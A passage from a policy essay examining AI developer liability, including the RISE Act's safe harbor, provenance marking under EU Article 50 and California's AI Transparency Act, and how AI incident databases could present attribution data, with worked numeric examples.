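- A model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape the product's behaviour.
- Clear documentation for professionals about known failures and suitable uses.

The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer would also lose the protection by failing to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault, if that failure caused harm.

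Suppose a hospital's AI tool misses a tumour on a scan. If the developer met the bill's conditions for immunity, the patient could sue only the doctor or the hospital. But if even a careful doctor would have missed the tumour, the patient might receive nothing, even if the developer was negligent. This is the strongest objection to the bill. Its sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, replies that the bill does not grant blanket immunity and that professionals remain responsible for their advice (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). Her reply is reasonable when the doctor was careless, but it doesn't help a patient whose doctor was careful.

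The bill also rewards a kind of transparency that doesn't require traceability. A model card describes for doctors what a product can do, but it doesn't help anyone trace a particular output to the product, so a developer could qualify without keeping any logs.

A safe harbor for traceability would make logs or other provenance signals a condition. Suppose the full penalty is $10 million, and logs raise the developer's chance of getting caught from 20% to 80%. Without logs it expects to pay $2 million. It would be no worse off with logs if the penalty for developers that keep them were $2.5 million, since 80% of that is also $2 million. In general, the developer loses nothing by keeping logs if

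penalty with logs ≤ full penalty × chance of detection without logs ÷ chance of detection with logs

Such a discount should apply to fines and punitive damages rather than to compensation, so that victims don't pay for it. The discount would do little to improve safety by itself, because the developer's expected payment would stay at $2 million. Safety could improve only if the developer learned from its logs or the full penalty were higher.

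The RISE bill seems unlikely to become law in its current form. AIP's tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction.

### Mandatory marking

A law can require provenance signals instead of rewarding developers for adding them. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. The duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until 2 February 2027, and the European Parliament favoured a shorter extension.

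Article 50 requires a mark showing that content is artificial, but the mark need not name the developer. The rule could therefore help people recognise AI content without raising the rate at which developers are identified.

California's AI Transparency Act is more useful for attribution because it requires hidden marks to convey, as far as technically feasible, the provider's name, the system and its version, and when the system made or altered the content. Providers must also offer a free detection tool. The law covers images, video and audio from publicly available generators with more than a million monthly users. In 2025 the state moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. It also added duties for large online platforms from January 2027, including a ban on knowingly removing certain provenance data.

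Suppose three generators each make 100 harmful images. Company A already marks its images, company B does so only occasionally, and the third generator is an open-weight model that people run on their own computers:

| | A | B | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a named developer before the law | 90 | 30 | 5 |
| Share of named cases | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Cases with a named developer after the law | 90 | 85 | 5 |
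| Share of named cases | 50% | 47% | 3% |

The law nearly removes the difference between the two companies, but the open-weight model, which made a third of the images, still accounts for only 3% of the named cases. The EU's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50's marking requirement, so the problem is mainly practical. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model may be able to delete the step that adds the mark.

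From January 2027, California will also ban hosting platforms from knowingly offering generators that don't add the required marks. That could reduce the supply of unmarked models, though people could still get them from foreign sites or use copies they already have.

Marking could make the remaining counts less accurate, because people who want to deceive others have the most reason to switch to an unmarked generator. If the creators of 40 of A's images switched to the open-weight model, A's recorded count would fall and the source of many of the harms would become unidentified, but the total number of harms would not fall. The mandate would still improve one incentive, because a company that can't choose how traceable it is can reduce its liability only by making its product safer, as in Pouliot and Sumner's model of food safety.

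Neither law would do much to improve vulnerability counts. California's law doesn't cover text, and although Article 50 does, it is unclear whether that includes computer code. Even if it does, a mark in the code might not survive in a project's history as a commit trailer does. Coding tools therefore need a separate standard, perhaps one that the large code-hosting sites agree on.

### Rules for publishing incident data

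Database editors could reduce the penalty without waiting for a new law. They could show the unidentified cases beside every ranking and separate companies' own reports from what outsiders found. Suppose a database contains these cases about two chatbots:

| Source | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | No developer named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims, journalists and courts | 20 | 18 | 50 |
| The developer's own monitoring | 70 | 2 | 0 |
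| Safety tests | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 105 | 25 | 50 |

Outsiders found almost the same number of cases for A and B (first row), and the 50 unidentified cases could easily reverse the order. Yet the totals make A look more than four times as harmful as B.

Companies could exploit this separation if readers ignored self-reported cases. A company that expected a newspaper story could publish its own account a day earlier so that the case would be listed as self-reported. Editors should record every independent source for a case, and count it as an outside finding if a victim or journalist also discovered it. They should keep self-reported cases visible, because some involve serious harm that nobody else could have found.

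Showing the unidentified cases may lead readers to assume that most of them belong to the best-known company, which would bring back the guessing that the AI Incident Database forbids. Reporting a range for each chatbot would make this less likely. In the example, if every unidentified case involves either A or B, the outside findings would be 20 to 70 for A and 18 to 68 for B.

Identification rates would be the most useful addition, but nobody knows them for most products, and a bad estimate could be worse than no estimate. Editors usually know how they identified the developer in each case, whether from a watermark, a commit trailer, a court document or the company's own statement. Recording this would take little effort, and researchers could then leave out the cases that depended on a mark and see whether the ranking changed. This check would not work for Georgia Tech's tracker, which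 finds its cases through signatures and would have almost none left. For a general database, it would show how much of a company's lead came from marks that its rivals don't use.
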